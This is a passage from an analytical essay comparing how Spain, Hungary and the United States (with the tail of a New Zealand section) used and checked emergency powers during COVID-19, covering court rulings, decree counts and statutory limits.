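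Public trust is a weaker defence than it appears, because people who trust an announcement are less likely to check it, so a mistaken one restricts them more. Ardern had asked the public to treat the government as its "single source of truth", and the government was wrong about the law on this point. The police were also making arrests, which do not require consent.

However, the ruling is less dangerous than critics feared, because the court refused to set the precedent that worried them. It held that an official announcement backed by threats can itself breach the Bill of Rights, which should make a future government more careful. The ruling also doesn't help a government that lacks the power altogether. Nor did it excuse officials in the way Gross proposed, where they knowingly break the law and ask the public to forgive them. The judges thought that those who made the statements were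 most likely mistaken about what the order covered or what the police could enforce.

The ruling came more than four months after the gap had closed and required nobody to do anything. Such a ruling was tolerable for nine days of a popular policy, but it would have been a poor safeguard in late 2021, when the mandates were dividing the country and, in the Commission's words, some people "lost all faith in government". NZ Herald reports that the Commission warned in the first phase of its inquiry that this loss of trust may have damaged the country's ability to respond to another pandemic.

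Bloomfield told the court that in the rush there was "no time to sort out the exact details". The haste was real, but it is a better excuse for the first day or two than for the ninth. The judges had no doubt that he would have made the isolation order earlier if he had thought the lockdown needed it.

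## Spain: a constitutional emergency later ruled partly unlawful

On 14 March 2020 Spain's government declared a state of alarm, the mildest of three emergency levels in the country's Constitution, and the same decree confined people to their homes. Congress, the lower house of parliament, then voted about every two weeks on whether to extend it. In July 2021 the Constitutional Court held by six votes to five that the confinement had required the next emergency level up. The court abandoned that reasoning in 2024, but the 2021 result stands.

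### Alarm, exception and siege

Article 116 of the 1978 Constitution sets out who declares each level of emergency and for how long. Article 55 lists the rights that the two higher levels may suspend. A 1981 law describes the kinds of crisis that justify each level.

| | State of alarm | State of exception | State of siege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of crisis | Disasters, epidemics, shortages, stoppages of essential services | Grave disruption of rights, institutions, essential services or public order | Insurrection or force against the country's sovereignty, territory or constitutional order |
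| Who declares it | The government, which then informs Congress | The government, once Congress has authorised it | Congress, by absolute majority, on the government's proposal |
| Duration | 15 days; any extension needs Congress's approval | 30 days, renewable for another 30 | Congress decides |
| Effect on rights | May limit rights but suspend none | May suspend listed rights, including movement, assembly, privacy of the home and the right to strike | The same, plus detainees' rights to a lawyer and to know why they are held |

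*Ley Orgánica 4/1981, de 1 de junio* (BOE, 1981) allows all three levels of emergency only in extraordinary circumstances that the authorities cannot handle with ordinary powers. During a state of alarm, ministers may limit movement "at particular hours and places" or attach conditions to it.

The politicians who wrote Spain's Constitution disagreed about whether to include the state of alarm. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 148/2021, de 14 de julio de 2021* (2021), the judgment on the first lockdown, recounts that some wanted to delete it in case ministers used it "to limit rights without saying so". Its supporters replied that it was not a political instrument and that any government would need it to react quickly to natural or technological disasters.

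### From fortnightly votes to a six-month extension

Under Article 7 of the March decree, people could use public streets only for listed purposes, such as going to work or returning home, and normally had to go alone. The list ended with emergencies and "any other activity of a similar nature". The decree also closed schools and most shops.

Hardly anyone in Congress objected at first. According to *Restricción intensa versus suspensión de derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia* (Garrido López, 2026), three opposition leaders had asked for a state of alarm, the first being Santiago Abascal of the far-right Vox, and no party leader asked for a state of exception. On 25 March, 321 of the 350 deputies voted for the first extension, including all 52 from Vox. The second and third extensions won 270 and 269 votes. On 28 April, Vox's deputies challenged the decree in the Constitutional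 Court. Majorities were much narrower from May, but Congress approved six extensions in all, and the alarm ended on 21 June.

The government had some reason to think its March decree was lawful. Two days after Vox filed its case, a chamber of the same court refused to hear a union's appeal against a ban on a May Day protest, describing confinement and distancing as the only measures that had proved effective. The acting ombudsman and the Council of State, the government's senior advisory body, considered that the decree had not suspended any right.

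A second nationwide alarm began on 25 October 2020. It imposed a curfew from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., restricted travel in and out of regions, and put regional presidents in charge of applying many of the rules. On 29 October, Congress approved a single six-month extension, from 9 November to 9 May 2021. At the earlier pace, it would have voted about twelve times.

### Six votes to five

Vox's deputies accepted that the epidemic justified a state of alarm, but argued that an alarm may only limit rights and that the decree had suspended them. The court therefore asked first whether the 1981 law allowed this kind of measure, and then whether the measure amounted to a suspension. It would test the measure's proportionality only if it found no suspension.

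The confinement passed the first test, because the law lets ministers restrict movement and take the steps set out in infectious disease law, but it failed the second. People can normally walk down a street without explaining why, but the decree banned this by default for everyone, everywhere and at any hour, and allowed it only as an exception. The majority called this a restriction of "very high intensity" and concluded that freedom of movement had, in practice, ceased to exist, along with the rights to choose a home and to hold private gatherings. The court never formally applied the proportionality test to the confinement, though it said later in the judgment that it accepted the measures as necessary, suitable and proportionate.

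A government can declare a state of alarm alone. The majority's best argument was that if the government could also decide for itself that a national confinement merely limited rights rather than suspended them, it could use that label to avoid a prior vote in Congress.

The court's reasoning on the rest of the decree was less convincing. It upheld the closure of schools and most shops, and struck down only a power that let the health minister extend the business closures without a new report to Congress. It called the shop closures a very intense limit and not a suspension, partly because many kinds of shop were exempt, but the confinement had exemptions too. The distinction was convenient because Article 55 does not include the freedom to run a business among the rights that a government may suspend. If closing shops had counted as a suspension, no level of emergency could have permitted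 it. Garrido López cites the legal scholar Gabriel Doménech Pascual, who suspected that the court made the distinction to avoid this result.

The state of exception also requires a grave disruption of public order, and the dissenting judges saw none in March 2020. The majority read "public order" broadly to include the normal running of hospitals, schools and the economy. It wrote that in an epidemic this large "the quantitative becomes qualitative", and the effects matter more than the cause. It added that the line between natural and political emergencies had already blurred in 2010, when the government used a state of alarm against a walkout by air traffic controllers and placed them under military discipline.

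### What happened to fines and claims

The ruling came almost thirteen months after the first state of alarm ended. The Tribunal Constitucional let finished court cases, final administrative decisions and other legal situations created by the decree stand. It made an exception for punishments, so people fined for breaking the confinement rules could seek a review. The Constitution forbids penalties for conduct that was not an offence at the time, and the court had annulled the rule they had broken.

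The ruling did much less for people seeking compensation. The court held that the public had a legal duty to put up with the measures, so the ruling was not in itself a ground for a claim. It left open claims under the 1981 law, which provides for compensation in some cases. But the court's president, Juan José González Rivas, who dissented, argued that the provision created no independent right to payment.

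This favoured people who had broken the rule over those who had obeyed it and suffered losses. Another dissenter, Juan Antonio Xiol Ríos, complained that the majority never explained why anyone should have a duty to bear the effects of an unconstitutional rule. He would still have limited the ruling's effects, but for the better reason that health authorities might hesitate in the next emergency if choosing the wrong legal route could prove very expensive.

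### Would the higher level have been better?

Defenders of the ruling argue that a graded system protects people only if governments use the right grade. *Las garantías constitucionales en los estados de emergencia* (2022) argues that respect for constitutional guarantees must come first in interpreting emergency rules. If ministers can impose the heaviest restrictions under the lightest procedure, the prior vote and the time limit on the state of exception become pointless. A prior vote would probably have caused little delay in March 2020, since opposition leaders were already calling for action. Instead, Congress first voted on the confinement eleven days after it began.

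The time limit is a much more serious problem. A state of exception lasts 30 days and the government can renew it once, so Xiol calculated that the confinement would have had to end on 13 May 2020, however many people were still falling ill. Andrés Ollero, also dissenting, remarked that declaring a state of exception at the start of the pandemic would have told the public that the government could end the pandemic within a month or two. He thought avoiding the limit would require a "rather tortuous" reading of the Constitution. Ackerman's escalator has a similar weakness because its timetable also assumes a short emergency.

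The dissenters also thought a state of exception was more dangerous. While a right is suspended, it loses its constitutional protection, and police may gain powers to detain suspects or search homes at their discretion. Cándido Conde-Pumpido found it strange to protect rights by suppressing them when the public would gain only an earlier vote in Congress. This objection is weaker than the one about time, because the government has to name the rights it wants to suspend. Congress could therefore have suspended freedom of movement and left other rights untouched. Even in a state of exception, the 1981 law requires emergency measures to be strictly necessary and proportionately applied.

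Ollero had lived through several states of exception during the Franco dictatorship. He recalled that a duplicating machine could then be evidence of a crime, but that nobody ever stopped the Holy Week processions in his native Seville. The pandemic stopped them two years in a row. He argued that each level of emergency was meant for a different kind of danger, not a different degree of severity, and that a virus can require more disruption of daily life than a threatened coup.

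Xiol argued that Congress cured any defect from the missing vote when it approved the confinement on 25 March 2020, by the same kind of majority that a state of exception needs. The dissenters seem right that the state of exception was a poor tool for a long epidemic, but the majority had found a real gap. Ministers could confine the whole country for eleven days without asking the legislature. Xiol's remedy worked only because Congress agreed with them afterwards.

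Garrido López points out that courts in France, Italy and Germany upheld comparable restrictions and did not treat them as suspensions of rights. Those rulings are useful evidence about proportionality, but less useful for deciding which level of emergency Spain should have used because, as the majority noted, other countries do not have the same three-part division.

### Congress's part in the emergency

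Two rulings in October 2021 concerned the legislature's conduct and are easier to defend than the July judgment. López Basaguren (2022) analyses all three in *El Tribunal Constitucional frente a la emergencia pandémica*.

The first dealt with the partial closure of Congress. On 19 March 2020 the bureau that manages its business suspended procedural deadlines, and they did not resume until mid-April. Congress still met to vote on the state of alarm, but deputies' questions and bills stalled. The court held that this violated the deputies' right to do their job. Scrutiny matters most when ministers hold unusual powers, and Article 116 says parliament's work may not be interrupted during an emergency.

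The second is the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 183/2021, de 27 de octubre de 2021* (2021), on the second alarm. The court upheld the curfew and the regional closures. It found the six-month extension unconstitutional because of how Congress had approved it, not because of its length as such. Congress had approved the whole period without knowing which restrictions would apply, where, or for how long, and so had given up its power to reconsider them. The prime minister was due to report to Congress every two months, but deputies could not end the alarm by voting down a report. The court also rejected the transfer of powers to regional presidents, who do not answer to Congress for how they use them.

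### Levels that do not fit the event

After these rulings, ministers could not easily tell which level of emergency a future epidemic would require. María Luisa Balaguer, who had dissented in July, made this complaint in her separate opinion on the second alarm. Balaguer Callejón (2021) observed that home confinement now seemed to need a state of exception while a curfew did not, because the court looked first at the measures and only then at the situation that had prompted them. The Supreme Court, which deals with ordinary law, had added to the confusion in June 2021 by holding that existing health legislation could support general restrictions if the justification was strong enough. Together, the two courts' rulings left little use for the state of alarm.

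The Constitutional Court changed its position on 5 November 2024, in a case about a health law in the region of Galicia. It held that a right is suspended only when a formal declaration temporarily stops it from applying, and that a restriction does not become a suspension just because it is severe. A state of alarm can therefore impose very severe restrictions if they are proportionate. Garrido López welcomes the change and expects that an identical lockdown would now survive a challenge.

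Five judges objected that a government could now avoid the higher level's safeguards simply by not declaring a suspension. Garrido López replies that a right under a state of alarm keeps its full protection in court. That is true, but the court took more than fourteen months to decide Vox's first case, whereas the higher level requires a vote before anyone is confined.

The underlying problem is that the drafters of the 1981 law classified emergencies by the crises they could imagine. They put epidemics under the state of alarm without foreseeing one that would require a national lockdown, and they designed the state of exception for unrest. Vox's own lawyers doubted that even the higher levels allowed ministers to confine everyone, since those powers seem to cover only particular places and people. Quite possibly, no level fitted. Classifying emergencies by severity, as the court tried to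 do in 2021, requires a threshold that judges can apply consistently, and they could not find one. The 2024 test is clearer, but it lets the government choose the safeguards again. The graded alarm in the International Health Regulations causes fewer problems, mainly because its higher level adds few powers.

A better law might attach the safeguards to specific measures. For example, any order confining a whole population could lapse unless Congress approved it within a few days and kept renewing it. This rule could apply whatever the cause of the emergency, with no fixed limit on how long the order could be extended. It would be close to McLean's principle that the more an order restricts daily life, the tighter the controls on it should be. Drafters would still have to guess which measures to list, and a new kind of crisis may require one they did not foresee.

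The Council of State and the Supreme Court both recommended legislative reform in 2021, but the BOE's consolidated text of the 1981 law still showed no amendments in 2024. Spain's current legal position therefore rests on a judgment that five members of the Constitutional Court disputed, and a later majority could reverse it again.

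## Hungary: rule by decree that outlasted the pandemic

Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" on 11 March 2020 because of COVID-19. Apart from a break of four and a half months that year, Hungary remained under one until May 2026, by which time the stated reason was the war in Ukraine. Parliament could have stopped the government ruling by decree at any time, but Orbán's Fidesz party and its Christian Democrat allies held two-thirds of the seats and never used that power against him.

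### Decrees with a 15-day life

Hungary's constitution, the Fundamental Law, contained six emergency regimes in 2020, most of them for war, armed attack or terrorism. The state of danger, in Article 53, covered natural disasters and industrial accidents that endangered life and property. The government could declare it without a vote and then issue decrees that suspended Acts of Parliament or departed from them, within the limits of a cardinal Act, which needs a two-thirds majority.

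Each decree lapsed after 15 days unless Parliament authorised the government to extend it. All decrees lapsed when the state of danger ended. The government decided when to end the state of danger, but Article 54 required it to do so once the conditions for declaring it no longer existed.

Article 53 did not mention epidemics, and *From constitutional risk management to constitutional risk management* argues that the declaration was therefore formally unconstitutional. But an epidemic is arguably a natural disaster, and none of the other five emergency regimes came closer to covering one.

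### The Act of 30 March 2020

On 20 March the government asked Parliament to replace the repeated votes with a single one. The result was the Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* (2020). Its main provisions were these:

- Section 2 let the government suspend Acts, depart from them or take "other extraordinary measures" by decree. The measures had to be necessary and proportionate to fighting the epidemic and its harmful effects.
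- Section 3 authorised the government to extend all its emergency decrees, including future ones, until the state of danger ended. It also confirmed the decrees issued since 11 March, and allowed Parliament to withdraw the authorisation early.
- Section 4 required the government to report regularly to Parliament or, if Parliament was not sitting, to the Speaker and the leaders of the party groups.
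- Section 5 kept the Constitutional Court running, online if necessary, and let its president permit departures from its rules of procedure.
- Section 6 stopped all by-elections and referendums until the state of danger was over.
- Section 8 left the repeal of the Act to Parliament once the state of danger ended.
- Section 10 added two offences to the Criminal Code, neither with an expiry date. Obstructing quarantine or similar measures carried up to three years in prison, or up to eight if someone died. Spreading false or misrepresented facts to a large audience during an emergency, in a way that could hinder the response, carried one to five years.

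The Act had no end date. Under the 15-day rule, a decree expired unless Parliament acted, but Section 3 kept it in force without any action by Parliament until a date that the government would choose.

### Repeal and replacement

In June 2020 the Hungarian National Assembly passed two laws. One of them, *Act LVII of 2020 terminating the state of danger* (2020), repealed the March Act, but only from the day the emergency ended. The Assembly could not end the emergency itself, so the law "calls on" the government to do so. The government ended it on 18 June.

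The other law, Act LVIII, dealt with the transition. Amnesty International Hungary (2020) and three other organisations noted, for example, that courts could postpone carrying out a sentence for up to six months because of the epidemic. Parliament also rewrote the rules on a "state of medical emergency" in the Health Act. Mészáros (2024) explains in *How Misuse of Emergency Powers Dismantled the Rule of Law in Hungary* that these rules let the government suspend any institution, programme or activity that could spread the disease. The rules were ordinary law, so the constitution's controls on emergency powers did not apply. The government declared a medical emergency on 17 June, just as the state of danger was ending.

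A power aimed at controlling infection is easier to defend than a general power to override Acts. But in adopting it, Hungary moved from one emergency regime to another with fewer constitutional controls.

### From the virus to the war

The state of danger returned with the second wave of infections.

| Period | Stated ground | What Parliament authorised |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March to 18 June 2020 | COVID-19 | Decrees until the government ended the emergency |
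| 4 November 2020 to 7 February 2021 | COVID-19 | Decrees for 90 days |
| 8 February 2021 to 31 May 2022 | COVID-19 | Decrees until 22 May 2021, then three extensions |
| 25 May to 31 October 2022 | War in Ukraine | Decrees until 1 November 2022 |
| 1 November 2022 to 13 May 2026 | War in Ukraine | The emergency itself, for up to 180 days at a time |

Parliament limited the second authorisation to 90 days in response to international criticism of the first, according to Mészáros. But in 2021 it repeatedly postponed the expiry of the third, although the government had lifted nearly all restrictions by the summer. A hunting exhibition that autumn, exempt from the limits on gatherings, drew 616,000 people by the government's count.

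For three months after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Hungarian government responded to the war under the pandemic emergency. Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, counted 44 emergency decrees in that period and judged that at least two-thirds clearly dealt with the war. Some were sensible, such as those that helped refugees find housing and work, but their legal basis was still the pandemic.

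Parliament created a new basis for rule by decree on 24 May, seven weeks after Orbán's coalition won another two-thirds majority. It amended the constitution to let the government declare a state of danger over a war or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one the same day. The two emergencies overlapped for a week, and the government transferred 37 pandemic decrees to the new one.

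Further amendments took effect in November 2022. Any "serious incident" endangering life and property could now justify a declaration. A declaration lasted 30 days, and Parliament could authorise extensions by a two-thirds vote, with no limit on their number. The amendments also removed the 15-day limit on decrees. Horváth compared three of the laws that authorised extensions and found them nearly identical. In each, the stated reason was that the war and its consequences in Hungary "have not changed in the recent period".

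### Tour buses and garden waste

Horváth's study is the most thorough count of what the government did with these powers. It covers all 3,160 government decrees from 11 March 2020 to the end of 2024, of which 1,081 were emergency decrees. These departed from 224 Acts. They departed most often from the Electricity Act, 37 times, and from the main Act on health care nine times. The government published its reasons for only ten of the 1,081.

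At least a hundred decrees had no connection to the pandemic or the war that Horváth could find, even after several readings in some cases. They included the following:

- permission for local councils to regulate the burning of garden waste, issued because of COVID-19;
- limits on teachers' right to strike, also issued because of COVID-19, with published reasons that attacked "left-wing-affiliated trade unions" and did not connect the right to strike with the disease;
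- a cut in value added tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 to 5 percent, because of the war;
- permission for a Catholic diocese to fell trees on school building sites, because of the war;
- public hearings without the public in attendance, because of the war, at a time when residents of some towns were opposing planned battery factories.

Other decrees were at least arguably connected to the pandemic. In April 2020 the government created a special economic zone in Göd, a town whose council opposed a large Samsung investment. The government said the zone would protect jobs that the pandemic had put at risk.

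The figure of a hundred rests on one scholar's judgement, and Horváth did not examine the content of every decree, so the true number could well be higher. The government never stopped using emergency decrees but, in its favour, it relied on them more when the danger was greater. They outnumbered ordinary decrees during the first wave and rose again when the war began, then fell below 20 percent of the total for most of 2024.

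### The position in late 2026

Parliament tightened the rules again while Orbán was still in office. From 1 January 2026, a decree could override an Act only if two-thirds of Parliament had authorised it, for a defined purpose and for at most six months (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect*). On 3 February, a new emergency decree ordered courts to end pending cases about a levy that local councils must pay to the state, including one brought by Budapest. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called the new safeguard "largely illusory" as long as the government controlled two-thirds of the votes in Parliament.

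Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026. Tisza calculated that at least 160 emergency decrees were still in force (Telex, *After six years special legal order ends in Hungary*, 2026), so Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger to the end of May. Instead, Parliament passed a law on 9 May that turned emergency decrees into permanent legislation, and the state of danger lapsed five days later (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary 6 year state of emergency ends*).

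The surviving rules include simplified administrative procedures and measures on energy supply, according to DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026). Critics had long asked the government to use ordinary law, but converting a large batch of decrees within a month of an election can't have left much time to examine each one.

Hungary has had no state of danger since then, but a separate migration emergency continues. It began in 2015 under the Asylum Act, outside the constitution's emergency chapter. The government can declare such an emergency if, for example, asylum seekers arrive at an average of more than 500 a day over a month, or under a looser test about threats to the border. Mészáros wrote in 2024 that the conditions had not been met for years. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reports that Magyar's government nevertheless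 extended the emergency to 31 December.

### The case for the government

The Hungarian Ministry of Justice defended the March 2020 Act the day after it passed, in its *Briefing from the Ministry of Justice concerning the Act on the containment* (2020). The ministry argued that parliament was still sitting and could revoke its authorisation at any time. It even called the Act the only exceptional measure in Europe that extended a parliament's powers over its government. It also said that the decrees had to be necessary and proportionate, that the Constitutional Court remained in session, and that general elections would go ahead as normal.

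The ministry also defended the new offence of spreading falsehoods. The existing offence applied only at the site of a danger, which made little sense in a pandemic. The new one covered deliberate falsehoods told to the public, and exempted opinions, forecasts and private conversations. Those limits answer part of the criticism, but the wording also covered true facts that someone had "misrepresented". A journalist reporting a shortage of hospital beds could not rule out being prosecuted for misrepresenting the facts.

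The comparison with other countries was fair in the spring of 2020. Every member state of the European Union had taken exceptional measures, and the constitutions of France, Spain and Italy also let the executive make law in some urgent situations. Gergely Gulyás, a minister, promised that Hungary's special legal order would "end sooner than in most European countries". The first state of danger did end quickly, three days before Spain's first state of alarm ended, and the March Act was in force for less than three months.

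Parliament went on passing laws and Orbán's government eventually lost an election, so the critics who compared the Act to the one that gave Hitler power to legislate in 1933 were badly wrong. Horváth also considers it an overstatement to say that Hungary was governed entirely by decree.

### What the critics answered

The Act reduced Parliament's control over decrees, contrary to the claim that it extended Parliament's powers. Under Article 53, Parliament could already end any decree by declining to extend it. The Act replaced that power with a right to withdraw consent, which is weaker because someone has to propose the withdrawal and win the vote.

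Later events greatly weakened the other two arguments. Horváth found that by 2025 Hungary and Ukraine were the only European countries to have kept a state of emergency for so long. No other European country had declared a constitutional emergency over the war, not even Poland or the Baltic states, which the war affected more directly. The early end in June 2020 is good evidence about the first wave, but weak evidence about a power that the government took up again that November and kept for five and a half years.

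The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, was more measured in its *Opinion on the constitutional amendments adopted by the Hungarian Parliament* (2021). The opinion reviewed the December 2020 amendment that rewrote the constitution's emergency chapter, not the March Act. Parliament had passed the amendment during a state of danger and without public consultation. The Commission welcomed the reduction from six emergency regimes to three and the two-thirds vote for extensions, but it objected to the haste and said that concentrating emergency powers in the government "cannot be considered an encouraging sign". It could not judge the full effect because the amendment left most of the details to later laws.

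Mészáros criticizes the government more sharply, arguing that with two-thirds of the seats it could have passed the same measures as ordinary Acts. Decrees were quicker and spared it questions from the opposition. The war made some urgent measures necessary, but it does not explain why the government used a decree rather than a bill to cut taxes for tour buses.

### A veto in friendly hands

Parliament's control over the government failed as a safeguard in every form that Hungary tried. The coalition did not withdraw its consent under the 2020 Act. It extended the expiry dates in 2021, and from 2022 it approved each extension of the war emergency, giving much the same reasons each time. Parliament could also repeal individual decrees, but a majority that supported the government had no reason to do so.

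Fortnightly votes would therefore probably not have ended the emergency, but they would have forced ministers to defend it in public more often. In Spain, such votes put pressure on the government because it had no majority of its own.

A two-thirds requirement gives the opposition a say only if the governing parties hold less than two-thirds of the seats. Ackerman's escalator would have required opposition votes within about five months, when it reached its 70 percent stage. But Orbán's coalition could amend the constitution by itself, so it could have removed the escalator.

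The Constitutional Court was supposed to be the other check, and could have enforced the rule that decrees must be necessary and proportionate to the danger. But Horváth notes that the governing majority had elected all the court's members, and that the court had consistently shown restraint in reviewing emergency measures. A duty to publish reasons for decrees might have helped journalists and voters even if the court stayed passive, but the justice minister had exempted emergency decrees in a 2019 rule.

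The safeguard that worked was general elections, which the ministry had said almost in passing in March 2020 would go ahead as normal, but it took two of them. Voters re-elected the coalition in April 2022, before it declared an emergency over the war, and could not judge that decision at the polls until April 2026.

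## United States: old statutes stretched to new uses

Congress passed six relief acts during COVID-19 but no general pandemic law, so Presidents Trump and Biden took most of their emergency powers from older statutes, several of them written to deal with wars, hurricanes or unsafe factories. These statutes worked well for moving money and relaxing rules. None clearly let the federal government close shops or keep people at home across the country, so governors did that under state law. When federal agencies used older statutes to restrict evictions and set vaccination rules, the Supreme Court blocked two of these measures in under five months.

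### Separate declarations, separate clocks

The American declarations rest on unrelated laws, each with its own decision-maker and time limit, whereas Spain's three levels of emergency come from a single article of its Constitution. *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021) describes how the American declarations began, and *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) covers how they ended.

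| Law | First used for COVID-19 | What it unlocked | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | 31 January 2020, by the health secretary | Contracts, investigations and waivers of some health department rules | 11 May 2023, after 13 renewals |
| National Emergencies Act | 13 March 2020, by the President | Standby powers in other statutes, such as calling up military reservists | 10 April 2023, by joint resolution of Congress |
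| Stafford Act | 13 March 2020, by the President | Federal disaster aid to states, tribes and territories | 11 May 2023, when the period for eligible costs closed |
| Defense Production Act | 18 March 2020, by executive order | Priority for government orders and money to expand production | No end date tied to COVID-19 |

The health secretary, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency the day after the WHO declared its own. Trump's declarations came six weeks later. Azar could waive many of the conditions attached to Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, only while a health emergency and a presidential one were both in force. He announced those waivers on 13 March and backdated them to the start of the month. Congress had already stopped requiring both declarations for some remote medical consultations.

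Federal law also uses the phrase "public health emergency" for other purposes. Azar made two findings that did not depend on the January declaration: one on 4 February so that regulators could authorise unproven tests and drugs, and one on 10 March to shield the makers of vaccines and other products from lawsuits.

Using the Stafford Act for COVID-19 was a stretch, because no president had previously used it to declare a nationwide emergency or a major disaster for an infectious disease. Even so, by February 2023 the federal disaster agency, FEMA, reported committing more than $100 billion under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Closing the Incident Period for the Stafford Act Declaration* (2023).

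Time limits did little to end these emergencies. A health emergency lapses after 90 days, but the health secretary can renew it without asking Congress. A national emergency lasts a year unless the president continues it. Congress can end one early by joint resolution, but only if the president signs it or two-thirds of both houses override a veto. Biden signed the resolution that ended the COVID-19 national emergency a month before he had planned to end it.

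Congress had also made the declarations harder to drop by tying benefits in fields as varied as farming, telecommunications and criminal justice to the duration of one or the other. Decisions about renewal therefore affected much more than the response to the virus, and the Congressional Research Service warned that it could be hard to determine how ending a declaration would affect a particular programme.

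### A statute that fitted, and kept growing

The main powers of the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, let the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, allocate scarce materials and pay for new factories. The government can use them without declaring an emergency. They must serve the "national defense", which the law defines broadly enough to include emergency preparedness, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act (DPA)* (2020) explains.

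Using the Defense Production Act for medical supplies was close to what Congress had intended. In its 2020 review, GAO, the audit office of Congress, identified 43 contracts and agreements initially worth about $3.9 billion. By September 2021 agencies had used the Act and related measures more than 100 times. Companies generally told GAO that the Act helped them get raw materials sooner and expand faster, but they were not neutral, since they had received awards under it. The health department had little experience with the law before the pandemic, and by the end of 2021 it still had no plan for using it next time.

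The broad definition has since allowed uses of the Act well beyond masks and ventilators. Biden used it for clean energy and, in 2023, to make AI developers report on their largest models. In July 2025, Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces some of that money to a gas pipeline into New York ($42 million), a coal export terminal in California (up to $75 million) and upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants (up to $425 million). Officials announced several projects alongside Republican candidates in the weeks before the November elections.

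Trump had first issued formal findings that gas and grid capacity were essential to national defence. Armies need fuel and power, and the Republicans who voted for the money had energy projects in mind, though they didn't write that into the law. But if a local transmission line counts as national defence, almost any industry could. A subsidy also doesn't force anyone to do anything, so fewer people have reason to challenge it in court than had reason to challenge the measures on rent and vaccination.

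Under the Act's sunset clause, most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend them by five years. In the meantime, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote an extension to 11 December into a stopgap funding bill. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap bill became law in early September.

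### The eviction moratorium

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from federally backed rental homes for 120 days, then let the ban lapse in July. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, imposed its own ban, which covered all residential property nationwide and carried criminal penalties. Congress extended that ban by one month in December, and the CDC then extended it three more times, to the end of July 2021.

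The CDC relied on section 361(a) of the 1944 Public Health Service Act. Its first sentence allows regulations "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" between states or from abroad. The second sentence lists what officials may do to enforce them, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and destroying contaminated animals, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary".

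Landlords' associations won a challenge to the eviction ban in a federal trial court in May 2021, but the judge suspended the ruling during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court left the suspension in place by one vote. Justice Kavanaugh thought the ban unlawful but voted with the majority because it had only weeks to run. The ban expired on 31 July. Three days later the CDC reimposed it in counties with substantial or high transmission. Biden said that most constitutional scholars doubted it would survive, but that the litigation would allow time to distribute rental aid.

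The eviction ban lasted another 23 days, until the Supreme Court ended it on 26 August in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), almost a year after the CDC had first imposed it. The unsigned majority opinion narrowed the first sentence of section 361(a) by relying on the second, which lists fumigation and other measures. The majority reasoned that those measures attack the disease directly, while an eviction spreads it across state lines only if the tenant moves to another state while infected.

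The majority would have rejected the ban even if the text had been ambiguous, because of its scope. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and it intruded on landlord and tenant law, which belongs to the states. The justices called section 361(a) "a wafer-thin reed on which to rest such sweeping power". They asked what limits the CDC's reading placed on its power, and whether the agency could also order free grocery deliveries to the sick or make manufacturers give away computers so that people could work from home.

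Justice Breyer, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, read the list as adding to the CDC's authority. One of the law's drafters had told Congress in 1944 that the second sentence was meant to expressly authorise inspections and similar steps. The CDC may impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions, and health officials had stopped landlords from removing influenza patients as early as 1920. Congress had also cited section 361 when it extended the CDC's ban. Breyer also objected to deciding the question without full briefing while there were 150,000 cases a day.

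The text supports Breyer's reading more than the majority admitted, since "other measures" has to mean something. But the government could name no limit on the power except the CDC's own view of what was necessary, which is a serious defect in any emergency power. Congress's one-month extension is ambiguous evidence. It suggests that legislators accepted the ban for January 2021, but they did not renew it even though they had a whole summer to do so.

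Biden's candour partly fits Gross's model, in which officials break the law openly and let the public judge them. But Biden never conceded that the order was illegal, and nobody asked Congress to ratify it afterwards.

### The vaccine-or-test rule

On 5 November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told employers with 100 or more staff to require either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA issued it as an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect on publication without the usual public comment.

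The 1970 law behind OSHA's vaccination and testing standard requires that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or physically harmful agents "or from new hazards", and that the standard be "necessary to protect employees from such danger". An appeals court in the South suspended the rule the day after it was published. All the challenges were then combined before another appeals court, which lifted the suspension on 17 December. The Supreme Court heard argument on 7 January 2022 and blocked the rule on 13 January, 69 days after publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) gives the sequence.

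The order in *NFIB v. OSHA* was provisional. The majority held only that the challengers were likely to win, but OSHA withdrew the rule within two weeks. The majority reasoned mainly that the 1970 law covers dangers of work, whereas people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. Regulating such "hazards of daily life" because most Americans have jobs would, it said, greatly enlarge the agency's authority. OSHA had never issued a similar rule in half a century, and a vaccination, unlike a hard hat, cannot be removed at the end of a shift. The majority accepted that OSHA could protect virus researchers, or people in unusually crowded workplaces.

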